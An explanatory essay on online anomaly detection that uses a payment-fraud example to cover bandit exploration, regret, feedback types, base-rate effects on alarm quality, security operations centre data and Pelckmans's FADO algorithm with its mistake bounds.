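# Exploration and exploitation in online anomaly detection: when to trust the current model and when to keep learning

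## How a detector judges and learns at the same time

Anomaly detection is the task of finding the few items in a body of data that do not fit the pattern of the rest, such as a card payment unlike the cardholder's others, a machine vibrating oddly, or a login from an unfamiliar country. An online anomaly detector does this on a stream, judging each input as it arrives. It usually starts with a poor picture of what ordinary inputs look like and improves it as the stream goes by, so it has to judge and learn from the same inputs. Writers on the subject often describe the resulting tension as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, a phrase from the theory of repeated gambles. The phrase fits some detectors exactly, but for others it is only a loose comparison.

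### The detection loop

Pelckmans (2017), in *FADO*, gives about the simplest detector that has all the parts. It represents each input as a point in space, and its normal model, meaning what it has learned about ordinary inputs, consists of a centre and a radius. At each step the detector does the following:

1. It receives an input.
2. It measures the distance from the input to the current centre. This distance is the anomaly score, a number for how poorly the input fits the normal model.
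3. If the distance is at least as large as the current radius, which acts as the threshold, it raises an alarm. Otherwise it lets the input pass.
4. It may then update the centre, the radius or both, and the next input meets the revised model.

Suppose the centre is at (2, 2) and the radius is 1. An input at (2.5, 2.5) lies about 0.71 from the centre and passes. An input at (3, 3) lies about 1.41 away and triggers an alarm. The detector could now shift its centre towards (3, 3), but it cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the input came from an honest customer or a thief. The shift would improve the model if this was an honest customer of a new kind, but if it was a thief, the next theft of the same kind would look more normal.

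Other detectors use the same loop with a different score. *Sequential Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Noise and Limited Feedback* (Raginsky, Willett and colleagues, 2009) describes one that scores each measurement by how likely it was given the earlier ones, then compares that likelihood with a threshold that changes over time.

For each input, a detector decides what to do with it (pass it, block it, raise an alarm or send it to a person) and whether, and by how much, to change its model of normal behaviour. Discussions of "exploration and exploitation" tend to blur these two decisions, but they can be made separately. A service can block a payment without updating its model, or let a payment through without counting it as an example of normal behaviour. A wrong action results in one stolen payment or one annoyed customer, while a wrong update distorts every later judgement until something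 corrects it.

### A payment service with 100 inspections a day

The running example is a payment service that handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are bad. Its staff can inspect 100 requests a day, and each inspection reveals whether the request was bad.

If the staff picked their 100 requests at random, they would find one bad request every ten days on average, whereas a detector that ranked requests perfectly would let them find all ten every day with 90 inspections to spare. Real detectors fall in between. Because there are so many good requests, a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of them produces about 100 false alarms a day, enough to take up all the staff's inspections.

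If anything, the payment service's proportions make the detector's task easier. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) lists among the difficulties of the real problem that genuine transactions far outnumber frauds and that investigators check only a small set of transactions promptly. *Detecting Suspicious Events in Fast Information Flows* (Pelckmans, Aboushady and Brösemyr, 2021) tested a detector called HALFADO on a million artificial transactions containing 30 frauds, about one-thirtieth of the payment service's rate. HALFADO began with a large stock of simple rules and discarded those that did badly. It sent 7% of the transactions for human inspection, whereas someone who knew in advance which two patterns carried the fraud would have needed to inspect only 0.05%. HALFADO needed the extra inspections to learn the patterns as it went. At 7%, the payment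 service would need 700 inspections a day, seven times what its staff can do.

### Bandit problems

The standard form of the exploration-exploitation trade-off is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the result only of the one it chose. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 because he was troubled by medical trials that kept allocating treatments blindly while evidence about the drug was coming in. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals learn, moved from testing mice in a maze to testing people at a two-lever machine.

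Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a two-option example to show why the obvious strategy fails. Option 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Option 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average, at 0.75. Without knowing this, the learner tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the higher average so far.

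With probability 1/4, the first try of option 2 pays nothing. The averages are then 0.5 for option 1 and 0 for option 2, so the learner takes option 1. Option 1 always pays 0.5, so the averages never change and the learner never tries option 2 again, which is the only way it could discover its mistake. The learner can also get stuck later, if option 2 pays at first and then a run of zeros pulls its average below 0.5. Including those cases, the chance of getting stuck is 1/3, or 1/2 if the learner chooses option 1 whenever the averages are equal.

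An inspection team can make the same mistake. In the artificial data that Pelckmans and colleagues used, 10% of the payments from Latvia to Germany were fraudulent, which made that route the best place to look for fraud. A team that inspected one of these payments would still have found it innocent nine times in ten. If the team then decided the route was clean and never went back, it would lose its best chance of finding fraud.

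### Regret

Regret measures how much a learner loses by having to learn. It is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed rule, chosen once the whole sequence is known. In the two-option problem, that rule is always to take option 2. A learner stuck on option 1 loses 0.25 more per round on average, so its regret is about 250 after 1,000 rounds and 2,500 after 10,000. Its regret grows in proportion to time because it has stopped improving. When a learner works, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

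For a detector, the rules might be possible thresholds. Suppose a miss (a bad request that passes without an alarm) adds 50 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1. If the detector makes 4 misses and 90 false alarms in a day, its loss is 290. If the best single threshold would have made 3 misses and 60 false alarms, a loss of 210, the detector's regret for the day is 80. Regret compares the detector only with the rules on the list, so if every threshold on the list misses half the bad requests, a detector can do the same and have zero regret.

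### Three ways to keep learning

The crudest way to keep a learner from getting stuck is to have it occasionally choose at random, a method called epsilon-greedy. The learner usually takes its current favourite, but with a small probability epsilon it picks an option at random. With epsilon at 5% and two options, it tries the neglected option about once in 40 rounds, which is enough to rescue the stuck learner above fairly soon. The drawback is that the random choices ignore what the learner has learned, so long after it has identified option 2 as better, it still picks option 1 about once in 40 rounds. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, if the designer sets epsilon well for the length of the run, the regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 2/3.

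The upper confidence bound method, a form of optimism under uncertainty, directs extra tries to the options the learner knows least about. The learner adds to each option's average a bonus that shrinks as it tries the option more often, then takes the option with the highest total. Suppose the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tries, a simplification of the formula Foster and Rakhlin use. After one unlucky try, option 2 has a total of 0 + 1 = 1. Option 1 starts at 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, but its bonus falls with each try, and after five tries its total is about 0.95, so the learner goes back to option 2. The learner abandons an option only after enough tries to show that it is worse. Regret grows roughly as the square root of T, and no method can improve on this by more than a modest factor in the worst case.

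In Thompson sampling, the method from the 1933 article, the learner keeps a probability for each hypothesis about the options that fits what it has seen. It draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and takes the option that is best under it. The learner still occasionally chooses an option that is probably worse but poorly known, and does so less often as evidence against that option accumulates. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the first proof that the method's regret grows only logarithmically on a fixed problem did not come until 2012, from Agrawal and Goyal.

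### What the detector gets to find out

Once a detector learns that a request was bad, it knows how every possible action would have turned out, since passing the request would have been a miss and flagging it would have been correct. A slot machine player, by contrast, sees only the pay-off of the lever pulled. The important question for a detector is which inputs it learns the truth about, and there are three main cases.

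Under full feedback, the detector learns the correct label of every input, whatever action it took. The payment service would have full feedback if cardholders reported every fraud, so that all 10,000 requests from a given day had correct labels by the end of the month.

Under alarm-only feedback, the detector learns the truth only about inputs that raised an alarm. The theoretical literature calls this apple tasting, after a sorter who finds out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) defines it for a learner that predicts 0 or 1 and receives the true answer only when it predicts 1. Fraud detection often works this way. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes how investigators phone the cardholders behind the alerts, label each payment genuine or fraudulent, and return the labels to the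 system. In other applications, the feedback comes from inputs that raised no alarm. Raman and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, whose users can complain about the mail it lets through but often never check the mail it removed.

Under queried feedback, the detector learns whether an input is anomalous only if it has that input inspected, and it may choose any input, flagged or not. The payment service's 100 inspections are queried feedback if the staff will look at whatever the detector sends them. The detector of Raginsky and colleagues also uses queried feedback, since it adjusts its threshold using limited feedback from an end user.

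In theory, a detector's regret grows more slowly when its alarms reveal the truth than when it must take a separate action to find out. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) shows how regret against the best fixed action must grow over T rounds under different kinds of feedback. It grows as the square root of T when the detector always learns the truth, at about the same rate when it learns the truth only by raising an alarm, and as T to the power 2/3 when it learns the truth only through a separate action that always incurs a loss. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 100 against about 460, before constants. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) points out that in apple tasting, the alarm-only setting, the action that reveals the truth is also one of the choices that could be right. An alarm on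 a bad input is therefore both informative and correct, while an inspection made only for information adds a loss every time.

### When it counts as exploration

Exploration in the strict sense exists only where the detector's action changes what it observes. In the two-option problem, a learner that saw both pay-offs every round would not stay stuck on option 1, because option 2's average would climb towards 0.75 and the learner would switch. Foster and Rakhlin also conclude that the failure comes from partial feedback, not from data arriving in sequence. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of an investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning. By evening the prices of all the other stocks are public as well, so the investor gains nothing by buying a stock in order to learn about it.

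FADO fails this test, although Pelckmans describes its setting as an instance of the exploration-exploitation trade-off, in which an accurate model should be exploited and an imprecise one calls for further exploration. FADO receives every input in full whether or not it raises an alarm, and it never receives labels showing which inputs were anomalous. It must still decide whether to trust its model or revise it, and that decision can go badly wrong. But the decision is about how to use data it already has, so "exploration" is an analogy here.

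HALFADO judges and learns at the same time. A person inspects a transaction only if at least one of the surviving rules flags it, and the program drops rules according to the answers. If no rule flags a transaction, the program gets no answer about it. The credit-card system of Soemers and colleagues (2018) also judges and learns at the same time. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (Bouneffouf and Rish, 2019) describes exploitation in that system as investigating transactions that already look suspicious, and exploration as investigating others to improve the model. The payment service has to use the same 100 inspections for both.

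## What an alarm shows and what it does not

The payment service will spend most of its 100 daily inspections on alarms, so it needs to know what an alarm is evidence of. An alarm shows only that an input lies beyond the threshold, which can happen for several reasons.

Pelckmans gives two possible explanations for an alarm. The model of normal behaviour may still be inadequate, in which case the alarm is false and the detector has more to learn. Or the input may be faulty, in which case the model worked as it should. He adds that an alarm gives "reasons for suspicion", which often require further analysis, and does not establish that the input is faulty.

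Alarms may have two more causes once a detector has run for a while. Normal behaviour may have changed. For example, a model that was accurate in March may raise alarms in April on customers who have switched to a new way of paying. The input may also be legitimate but rare, such as a customer buying a wedding dress. Pelckmans initially assumes that some circle contains every normal input, which lets him leave out rare inputs. Without that assumption, even the best possible model raises some false alarms.

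The four causes call for different responses:

| Cause of the alarm | What to do with the input | What to do with the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| The model is inadequate | Let it pass | Extend the model to cover it |
| The input is bad | Block it | Leave the model alone |
| Normal behaviour has changed | Let it pass | Drop old data and learn from recent inputs |
| The input is good but rare | Let it pass | Leave the model alone |

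The anomaly score does not help the service choose a row, because a thief and an honest customer who make the same payment get the same score.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose the payment service's detector catches 90% of bad requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. On an average day it catches 9 of the 10 bad requests and raises about 100 false alarms, so about 8% of its alarms are true.

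In general, let p be the share of inputs that are bad, d the share of bad inputs that raise an alarm, and f the share of good inputs that raise one. Then

share of alarms that are true = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

which here is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083. The result is low because there are 999 good requests for every bad one, so a small error rate on the good ones outweighs a high success rate on the bad ones. The table varies the two rates:

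| Bad requests caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | True alarms | Share true | Bad requests among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 109 | 9 | 8% | 1 in 9,891 |
| 100% | 1% | 110 | 10 | 9% | none |
| 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 47% | 1 in 9,981 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 15 | 5 | 33% | 5 in 9,985 |

Detecting every bad request barely improves the share of alarms that are true, but cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten raises it, though only to 47%.

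Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be true. If it caught only 70% of the break-in records, 58% would still be true. But if it caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. He concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still lists the low share of true alarms among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which analysts see so many false alarms that they begin to miss real ones.

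Alarms that are true 8% of the time are still worth inspecting. Inspecting 100 alarms a day finds about eight bad requests daily, while inspecting 100 random requests a day finds about one every ten days.

### What silence implies

About one of the 9,891 requests that raise no alarm is bad, so a request that passes has roughly a 0.01% chance of being bad. Most people would accept that risk on a single payment.

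Silence is poor evidence about the detector, though. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss all 10 bad requests among 10,000, yet 99.9% of the requests it passed would be harmless, compared with 99.99% for the working detector. Axelsson notes the same effect in his formula, where harmless records are so common that a record that raises no alarm has a near-1 chance of being harmless whatever the detection rate.

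The two detectors differ in the share of bad requests they miss, which is 100% for one and 10% for the other. The service cannot calculate this share from its alarms, and estimating it by inspection is slow. With the detector that misses 10%, if the staff spent all 100 daily inspections on randomly chosen requests that had passed, they would find a missed bad request about every 99 days. With a detector that caught only half of the bad requests, it would still take them about 20 days to find each one.

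### Inspecting the alarm

Inspection gives the most direct evidence about an alarm. For example, staff might phone a cardholder to ask whether they made a payment. The answer separates bad inputs from good ones, but a single "yes" does not show whether the model was inadequate, the customer's habits had changed, or the purchase was a one-off.

Inspectors also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of an AI agent that investigates security alarms, estimates that experienced human analysts working under time pressure recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. If the payment service's inspectors checked all 109 alarms, recognised 90% of the bad requests and cleared 75% of the good ones, their list of confirmed cases would contain about 8 real frauds and 25 honest customers. The payment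 service may do better than this, because a phone call to a cardholder probably gives a clearer answer than a page of network logs. But if it fed such a list back to the detector as examples of fraud, three quarters of the examples would be wrong.

More inspection is therefore not always better. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which analysts are 90% accurate. When the analysts review all of the alarms instead of 12%, the probability that a false alarm leads to action falls from 0.126 to 0.007. The probability of detecting a real attack also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885, because analysts can mistakenly dismiss any real attack they review.

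How well a person judges an alarm depends partly on what information they check. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests what to check for a given alarm, such as packet counts or traffic content. In an experiment, 13 people without security training classified network events 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time with the suggestions. The group was small, and security professionals may gain less.

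### Looking at a run of alarms

Alarms that arrive together can reveal more about their cause than a single alarm can. If 60 alarms in an hour all concern payments from the same new version of a phone app, a change in the app is a more likely cause than 60 unrelated thefts.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ideas of this kind on eight collections of security alarms. One idea was that a misconfigured program or a change in ordinary activity sets off the same rule many times, whereas an attack with several steps sets off several different rules. They scored each alarm by how many different rules had fired on the same machine around the same time, then measured how often a randomly chosen real alarm scored higher than a randomly chosen false one. An uninformative score would give 50%. Counting different rules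 within about an hour gave 87% on average and beat chance on all eight collections. Ranking alarms by the severity level assigned by the rule's author gave 72%.

One dataset came from 44 servers at a real company, where the researchers staged an attack during a week of ordinary work. Six rules produced 15,060 alarms, of which 1,866 came from the attack. The number of different rules that fired separated the attack alarms from the rest almost perfectly, while severity levels did no better than chance.

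The method has two weaknesses. First, it works best with hindsight, and a detector that must decide at once can use only earlier alarms. When Uetz and colleagues applied that restriction, the average for the methods that count nearby alarms dropped from 79% to 70%. Second, a run of identical alarms can still come from an attack. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an intruder who took over a database server and used it to probe other machines. The server set off 1,100 alarms in about four hours, 1,069 of them of one kind. An analyst who dismissed repetitive alarms as misconfiguration would have thrown away nearly all the evidence. The risk is greater in payments, since a thief with a list of stolen card numbers has every reason to repeat a trick that works.

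### Comparing a fast learner with a slow one

A detector can also run two normal models side by side, one that learns quickly and one that learns slowly. Suppose both track the average payment at a shop, which has long been €40. After each payment, the fast model moves 10% of the way towards the new amount and the slow model moves 0.1% of the way. If the shop raises its prices and customers start paying €60, then after 20 payments the fast model's average is about €57.60 and the slow model's is about €40.40. A payment of €60 now looks odd under the slow model and ordinary under the fast one, which suggests that normal behaviour has changed.

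A single large payment can look like a price rise, since one payment of €240 moves the fast model from €40 to €60 at once. The service can tell the two apart by waiting, because after 20 more payments of €40 the fast model is back at about €42.40. Waiting does not help it tell a price rise from theft, because a thief who makes 20 payments of €60 moves the fast model exactly as the price rise did. And if prices rise slowly enough for the slow model to follow, the two models never disagree. Formal tests for changed behaviour refine the comparison but have to deal with the same problems.

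Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, describe a related measure called Bayes factor surprise, which divides an input's probability under an untrained model by its probability under the trained model. A high ratio means that training has made the model worse at predicting this input, which is a reason to doubt the training. They caution that the result depends heavily on how the designer sets up the untrained model, a choice that is difficult and often subjective.

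### Surprise that more data would remove

Some alarms stop once the detector has seen more inputs of the same kind, while others continue however many it sees. The usual measure of surprise does not distinguish the two, because it depends only on how improbable the input was. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Each throw lands on a very improbable spot, so it is very surprising by this measure, even after a million other throws, but nobody learns anything from it.

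A detector can instead measure how much an input changes the model. Suppose a shop's payments have averaged €40 and a payment of €70 arrives. If the average comes from 9 earlier payments, the new one moves it to €43. If it comes from 999, the new one moves it to €40.03. The payment is €30 above the earlier average in both cases, but the model learns much more from it in the first case.

This measure fails in the opposite way, because each new input changes the model less as data accumulates. Wang and colleagues call this a "stubborn" learner, which can overlook something rare and important. Their example is the physicist Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lived far longer than others of its class. One such observation would hardly have changed a belief based on all the earlier particles, so a detector of this type would have treated it as an oddity. A small change to the model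 can therefore mean either that the input was noise or that the model has become too rigid to learn from it.

The more reliable check is to watch whether alarms become less frequent as more inputs of the same kind come in. If a new bakery's customers trigger 20 alarms in the first week, 5 in the second and none in the third, the detector was missing data about the bakery. If an auction house triggers 5 alarms a week all year, its prices are probably erratic, and further learning will not reduce the alarms.

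### Alarms in security operations centres

The best field evidence on alarm quality comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks and work through its alarms. Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million network alarms, recorded over four years, from the centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre averaged about 134,000 alarms a day in the first part of that period and about 25,000 in the second. Even after it began blocking some sources automatically, about 13,800 alarms a day remained for a team of nine.

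They then sorted the 14.4 million alarms from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

| Cause | Share of alarms |
|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.01% (1,114 alarms) |
| Attacks that failed | 27% |
| Real events with a legitimate explanation | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Security staff call the 49% benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched as intended but the organisation had a good reason for the activity. About 2.7 million of these alarms came from outside firms testing the centre's defences by arrangement. Another 2.5 million were about failures in the logging system rather than attacks. The figures come from one centre with an unusually open research network and exclude alarms from software on individual machines, so other organisations will have a different mix.

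Analysts elsewhere describe their alarms similarly. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, who confirmed that their tools produced many false alarms, and then interviewed 21, who attributed most of the supposed false alarms to benign triggers. This may explain a disagreement in the research on analysts' working lives. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites several studies that link the volume of false alarms to burnout, and one, by Kokulu and colleagues, whose interviewees did not regard false alarms as a main problem. The 18 people in that study did complain about the number of alarms. If most of those alarms were benign triggers, the analysts could reasonably feel overwhelmed while believing that their tools were working correctly.

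For the payment service, a "false alarm" can be either a legitimate payment that is unusual or an ordinary payment that the detector wrongly flagged as unusual. If a customer really did spend €4,000 in a foreign city at 3 a.m., the payment was not fraud, but the detector correctly flagged it as unusual.

### Why many false alarms do not mean the model is still learning

A high share of false alarms does not by itself show that a detector is immature and will improve. Very few of the Illinois centre's alarms pointed to a successful attack, yet they came from predefined rules, which do not learn from data. The low proportion of bad inputs was enough to produce that result.

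Most of a detector's alarms can be false even after it has finished learning. Suppose the payment service knew the exact distribution of good requests and set its threshold so that 1% of them fell beyond it. It would raise about 100 false alarms on both day 10 and day 1,000, and about 92% of its alarms would be false each day. More data of the same kind would not help. To reduce false alarms, the service would need a new kind of information, such as whether the cardholder's phone was near the shop, or it would have to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

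A change in the number of false alarms over time is better evidence of learning than the number on any one day. If the threshold and the traffic stay the same and false alarms fall from 300 a day to 100 over ten weeks, the model has probably improved. But operators should first rule out other reasons the detector might raise fewer alarms.

### Why a quiet detector need not be accurate

Raising the threshold is the simplest of those ways. Suppose the payment service raises it until false alarms fall from 100 a day to 10 and bad requests caught fall from 9 to 3. The detector now produces 13 alarms a day, and 23% of them are true, up from 8%. If a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, as before, the daily loss has risen from 150 to 360, even though the detector looks much better to the staff.

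Pelckmans notes the same effect in his own detector. If the radius is too large, learning is very easy because there are hardly any alarms, but the detector can detect very little. Alarms can also be rare because the detector has learned to treat fraud as normal. Axelsson mentions that an attacker could gradually teach a detector to accept his activity as ordinary.

People often narrow their detectors by hand as well. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that in collections of detection rules, the exceptions maintainers add to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. An exception silences every later alarm that fits it, whereas dismissing an alarm affects only that alarm. If a payment service stopped checking payments to a popular travel site because customers kept complaining, it would have fewer false alarms but would no longer detect fraud there.

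The Illinois data include some of the attacks that raised no useful alarm. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alarm records, 4 set off no related network alarm. The intruders had mostly logged in through real users' accounts and then done little that was visible on the network, such as copying a few files or sending a few phishing emails. In the database server attack, too, no alarm came until the intruder started scanning other machines, and Yang and colleagues note that the attack might have been hard to detect if he had stayed dormant. Account owners reported 2 of the 4 attacks that the network alarms missed, and the centre learned of the other 2 from outside parties or other tools.

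## Learning only from alarms

Pelckmans designed FADO, the detector with a centre and a radius, to learn only from its alarms, and proved a limit on how many it can raise. When it raises no alarms, it may be accurate or it may be missing anomalies, and its model stays the same in either case.

Pelckmans had fraud in mind. Statistical detectors usually assume that inputs come at random from a fixed source, but a thief trying to deceive the system does not behave that way. A statistical test also has a small chance of error every time it runs, so its false alarms accumulate over the stream. Pelckmans wanted a guarantee that would hold for any sequence of inputs, including one an opponent had chosen, and would not weaken with repeated use.

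### The algorithm

FADO's normal model is a centre w and a radius ε. This ε is a distance, unrelated to the epsilon of epsilon-greedy. In the basic version, the user fixes ε in advance and FADO learns only w, which starts at zero. An input at distance ε or more from w raises an alarm. FADO then adds one to its count of alarms m and moves w towards the input by a step of length 1/m^(1/2+τ). Inputs that don't raise an alarm leave w unchanged.

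The user also picks τ, a number between 0 and 1/2 that controls how fast the steps shrink. With τ at 0.1, the first four steps have lengths 1, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.44, and the hundredth has length 0.06.

Suppose ε is 1, τ is 0.1, and the inputs are single numbers whose true centre is 3. Five normal inputs arrive, followed by a faulty one:

| Input | Centre before | Distance | Alarm | Step | Centre after |
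|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | yes | 0.66 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.34 | yes | 0.52 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 0.82 | no | none | 2.18 |
| 3.5 | 2.18 | 1.32 | yes | 0.44 | 2.61 |
| 1.7 (faulty) | 2.61 | 0.91 | no | none | 2.61 |

The last input lies 1.3 from the true centre, so the correct rule would have flagged it. FADO misses it because its estimate of the centre is still 0.39 too low. With an error of that size, FADO is certain to catch only inputs more than 1.39 from the true centre.

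More data may not remove the error. If every normal input had been exactly 3, the centre would have stayed at 2.18 forever, and a faulty input at 1.2 would have passed as normal even though it lies 1.8 from the true centre. FADO stops at the first centre that accounts for the inputs it is receiving, rather than searching for the best one.

### The perceptron and the passive-aggressive detector

The idea of changing the model only after a mistake comes from the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. The perceptron sorts inputs into two classes with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions). After each guess it receives the correct answer, and it shifts the line only if the guess was wrong, by adding the input to its weights or subtracting it from them.

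In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes if some line separates the two classes with a gap, called the margin, on each side. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) proves this in a few lines. If every input lies within r of the origin and the best line has a margin of at least ρ, the perceptron makes at most r²/ρ² mistakes. This limit is called a mistake bound. With r = 10 and ρ = 1, it is 100 mistakes, regardless of the order of the inputs or the length of the stream.

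The perceptron's mistakes can be counted because its examples are labeled. FADO's data are unlabeled, so Pelckmans treats each alarm, together with the learning step that follows it, as one mistake.

An earlier method is closer to FADO. *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006) describes a family of learners that change only when an input doesn't fit, and then just enough to make it fit. One member uses the same ball as FADO. When an input lands outside the ball, the centre moves towards it by exactly the excess distance, so the input ends up on the edge.

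On the inputs above, this detector's centre would move from 0 to 2 at the first input, stay there for the next three, and move to 2.5 when 3.5 arrived. It would raise two alarms, compared with FADO's four. But a faulty input at 300 would then move the centre to 299. Crammer and colleagues recognised this risk and proposed versions with gentler updates, one of which caps the length of any step.

If some centre fits every input, the passive-aggressive guarantee limits the sum of the squared excess distances to the squared distance from the starting point to that centre, which is 9 in the example. It does not limit the number of alarms, because thousands of alarms with a tiny excess could fit under the same total. FADO's step length does not depend on the excess, which lets Pelckmans limit the number of alarms.

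### Why false alarms run out

Pelckmans's first theorem assumes the realisable case, in which some rule of the kind FADO is learning makes no errors on the stream. This means that every input lies within ε of a fixed true centre. The theorem also assumes a margin μ, so that every input lies within ε − μ of the centre. The stream therefore contains no faults, and every alarm is false. Under these assumptions, the number of alarms is bounded, however many inputs arrive.

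Pelckmans's own proof tracks how closely the learned centre lines up with the true one, much as Novikoff's does. A shorter argument follows a lemma of Crammer and colleagues and tracks the distance between the two centres:

1. An input that raises an alarm lies at least ε from the current centre and at most ε − μ from the true centre. It follows that the true centre lies at least μ ahead of the current one, measured along the direction of the step.
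2. A step of length s therefore changes the squared distance between the two centres by at most s² − 2sμ. The 2sμ is progress, and the s² allows for overshooting.
3. The squared distance begins at a fixed value and cannot fall below zero. Adding up all the steps gives

2μ × (sum of the step lengths) ≤ (starting distance)² + (sum of the squared step lengths)

With τ at 0.1, the squared step lengths sum to at most about 5.6, while the sum of the step lengths themselves grows without limit, roughly as m^0.4. If alarms went on forever, the left side would overtake the right, so the alarms must stop.

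In the worked example, the starting distance is 3 and the normal inputs lie within 0.5 of the true centre, so the margin is 0.5. With these values, the inequality limits false alarms to about 110 over an endless stream, and only 4 occurred. A margin of 0.05 would raise the limit to about 27,000. In Pelckmans's general form, the limit is proportional to (D²/μ)^(2/(1−2τ)), where D is the starting distance. At τ = 0.1 the exponent is 2.5.

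A larger margin lets FADO learn more from each alarm. When normal inputs stay well inside the boundary, one that falls outside FADO's circle shows that the circle is badly placed. When they lie close to the boundary, an alarm may mean only that the circle's centre is slightly off, and the update may overshoot and add more error than it removes.

The step lengths must add up to infinity so that the centre can travel as far as it needs to, and their squares must have a finite sum to limit overshooting. A larger τ reduces the sum of squares but raises the exponent, which reaches 10 at τ = 0.4.

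The theorem makes no assumptions about the order of the inputs or how they arise, which is its advantage over a statistical guarantee. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2025) gives a statistical guarantee for inputs that come independently from one source. With high probability, once its detector has seen enough inputs, it keeps the share of false alarms below a level the user chooses. That still allows false alarms to continue indefinitely, whereas FADO's ceiling covers the whole stream. However, FADO requires every legitimate payment, even one for a wedding dress, to fall inside the circle, and statistical detectors do not.

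FADO's performance depends on the units of the data, because its first step has length 1 whatever the unit is. Pelckmans also writes that rescaling the data would make no difference, which is wrong for a change of units. Suppose every payment is €40 and the radius is €10. FADO must move its centre from 0 to past 30 before it stops raising alarms, which takes just over 580 alarms. If the service records the same payments in cents, the centre must pass 3,000, which takes about 50 million alarms. At 10,000 payments a day, every payment would raise an alarm for more than 13 years. Anyone using FADO should first scale the data so that the radius is close to 1, or start from a sensible guess at the centre.

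### How abnormal an input must be

A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy any limit on false alarms, so Pelckmans's second theorem concerns detection. When a new input arrives at distance ε + δ from the true centre, after a run of inputs that all lie within ε of it, FADO will flag the new input if δ is at least a constant times D²/m^((1−2τ)/4), where m is the number of alarms so far.

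The requirement loosens very slowly as alarms accumulate. At τ = 0.1 the power of m is 0.2, so halving the δ that FADO can be sure of catching takes 32 times as many alarms. The first theorem, however, limits how many alarms there can be. If every normal input had been 3, FADO would have stopped raising alarms after the third, and its detection guarantee would never have improved. The detection theorem also leaves its constant unspecified, so an operator cannot use it to calculate how large a fraud would escape on a particular stream.

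### When the stream contains faults

Real streams contain faults, and FADO moves its centre towards any fault that raises an alarm. Each fault does little damage because the step length does not depend on how far away the input is. After the run above, the next step has length 0.38, so a faulty input at −3 or −300 would move the centre from 2.61 to 2.23.

Pelckmans compares this behaviour to a median rather than a mean. Four payments of €40 and one of €1,000 have a mean of €232 and a median of €40. Cardot, Cénac and Zitt (2011), in *Efficient and fast estimation of the geometric median in Hilbert spaces*, study the geometric median, which extends the median to points with many coordinates and is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. They show that a learner can estimate it from a stream by making small corrections. Each correction is towards the latest input, and its size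 doesn't depend on how far away that input is. FADO's corrections work the same way, but FADO makes them only after alarms.

The protection works against single alarms but not against a long series of them. After 100 alarms, 17 more from the same direction move the centre by the circle's radius of 1. After 1,000 alarms, it takes about 65. A thief who can make that many flagged attempts can still move the circle unless somebody intervenes.

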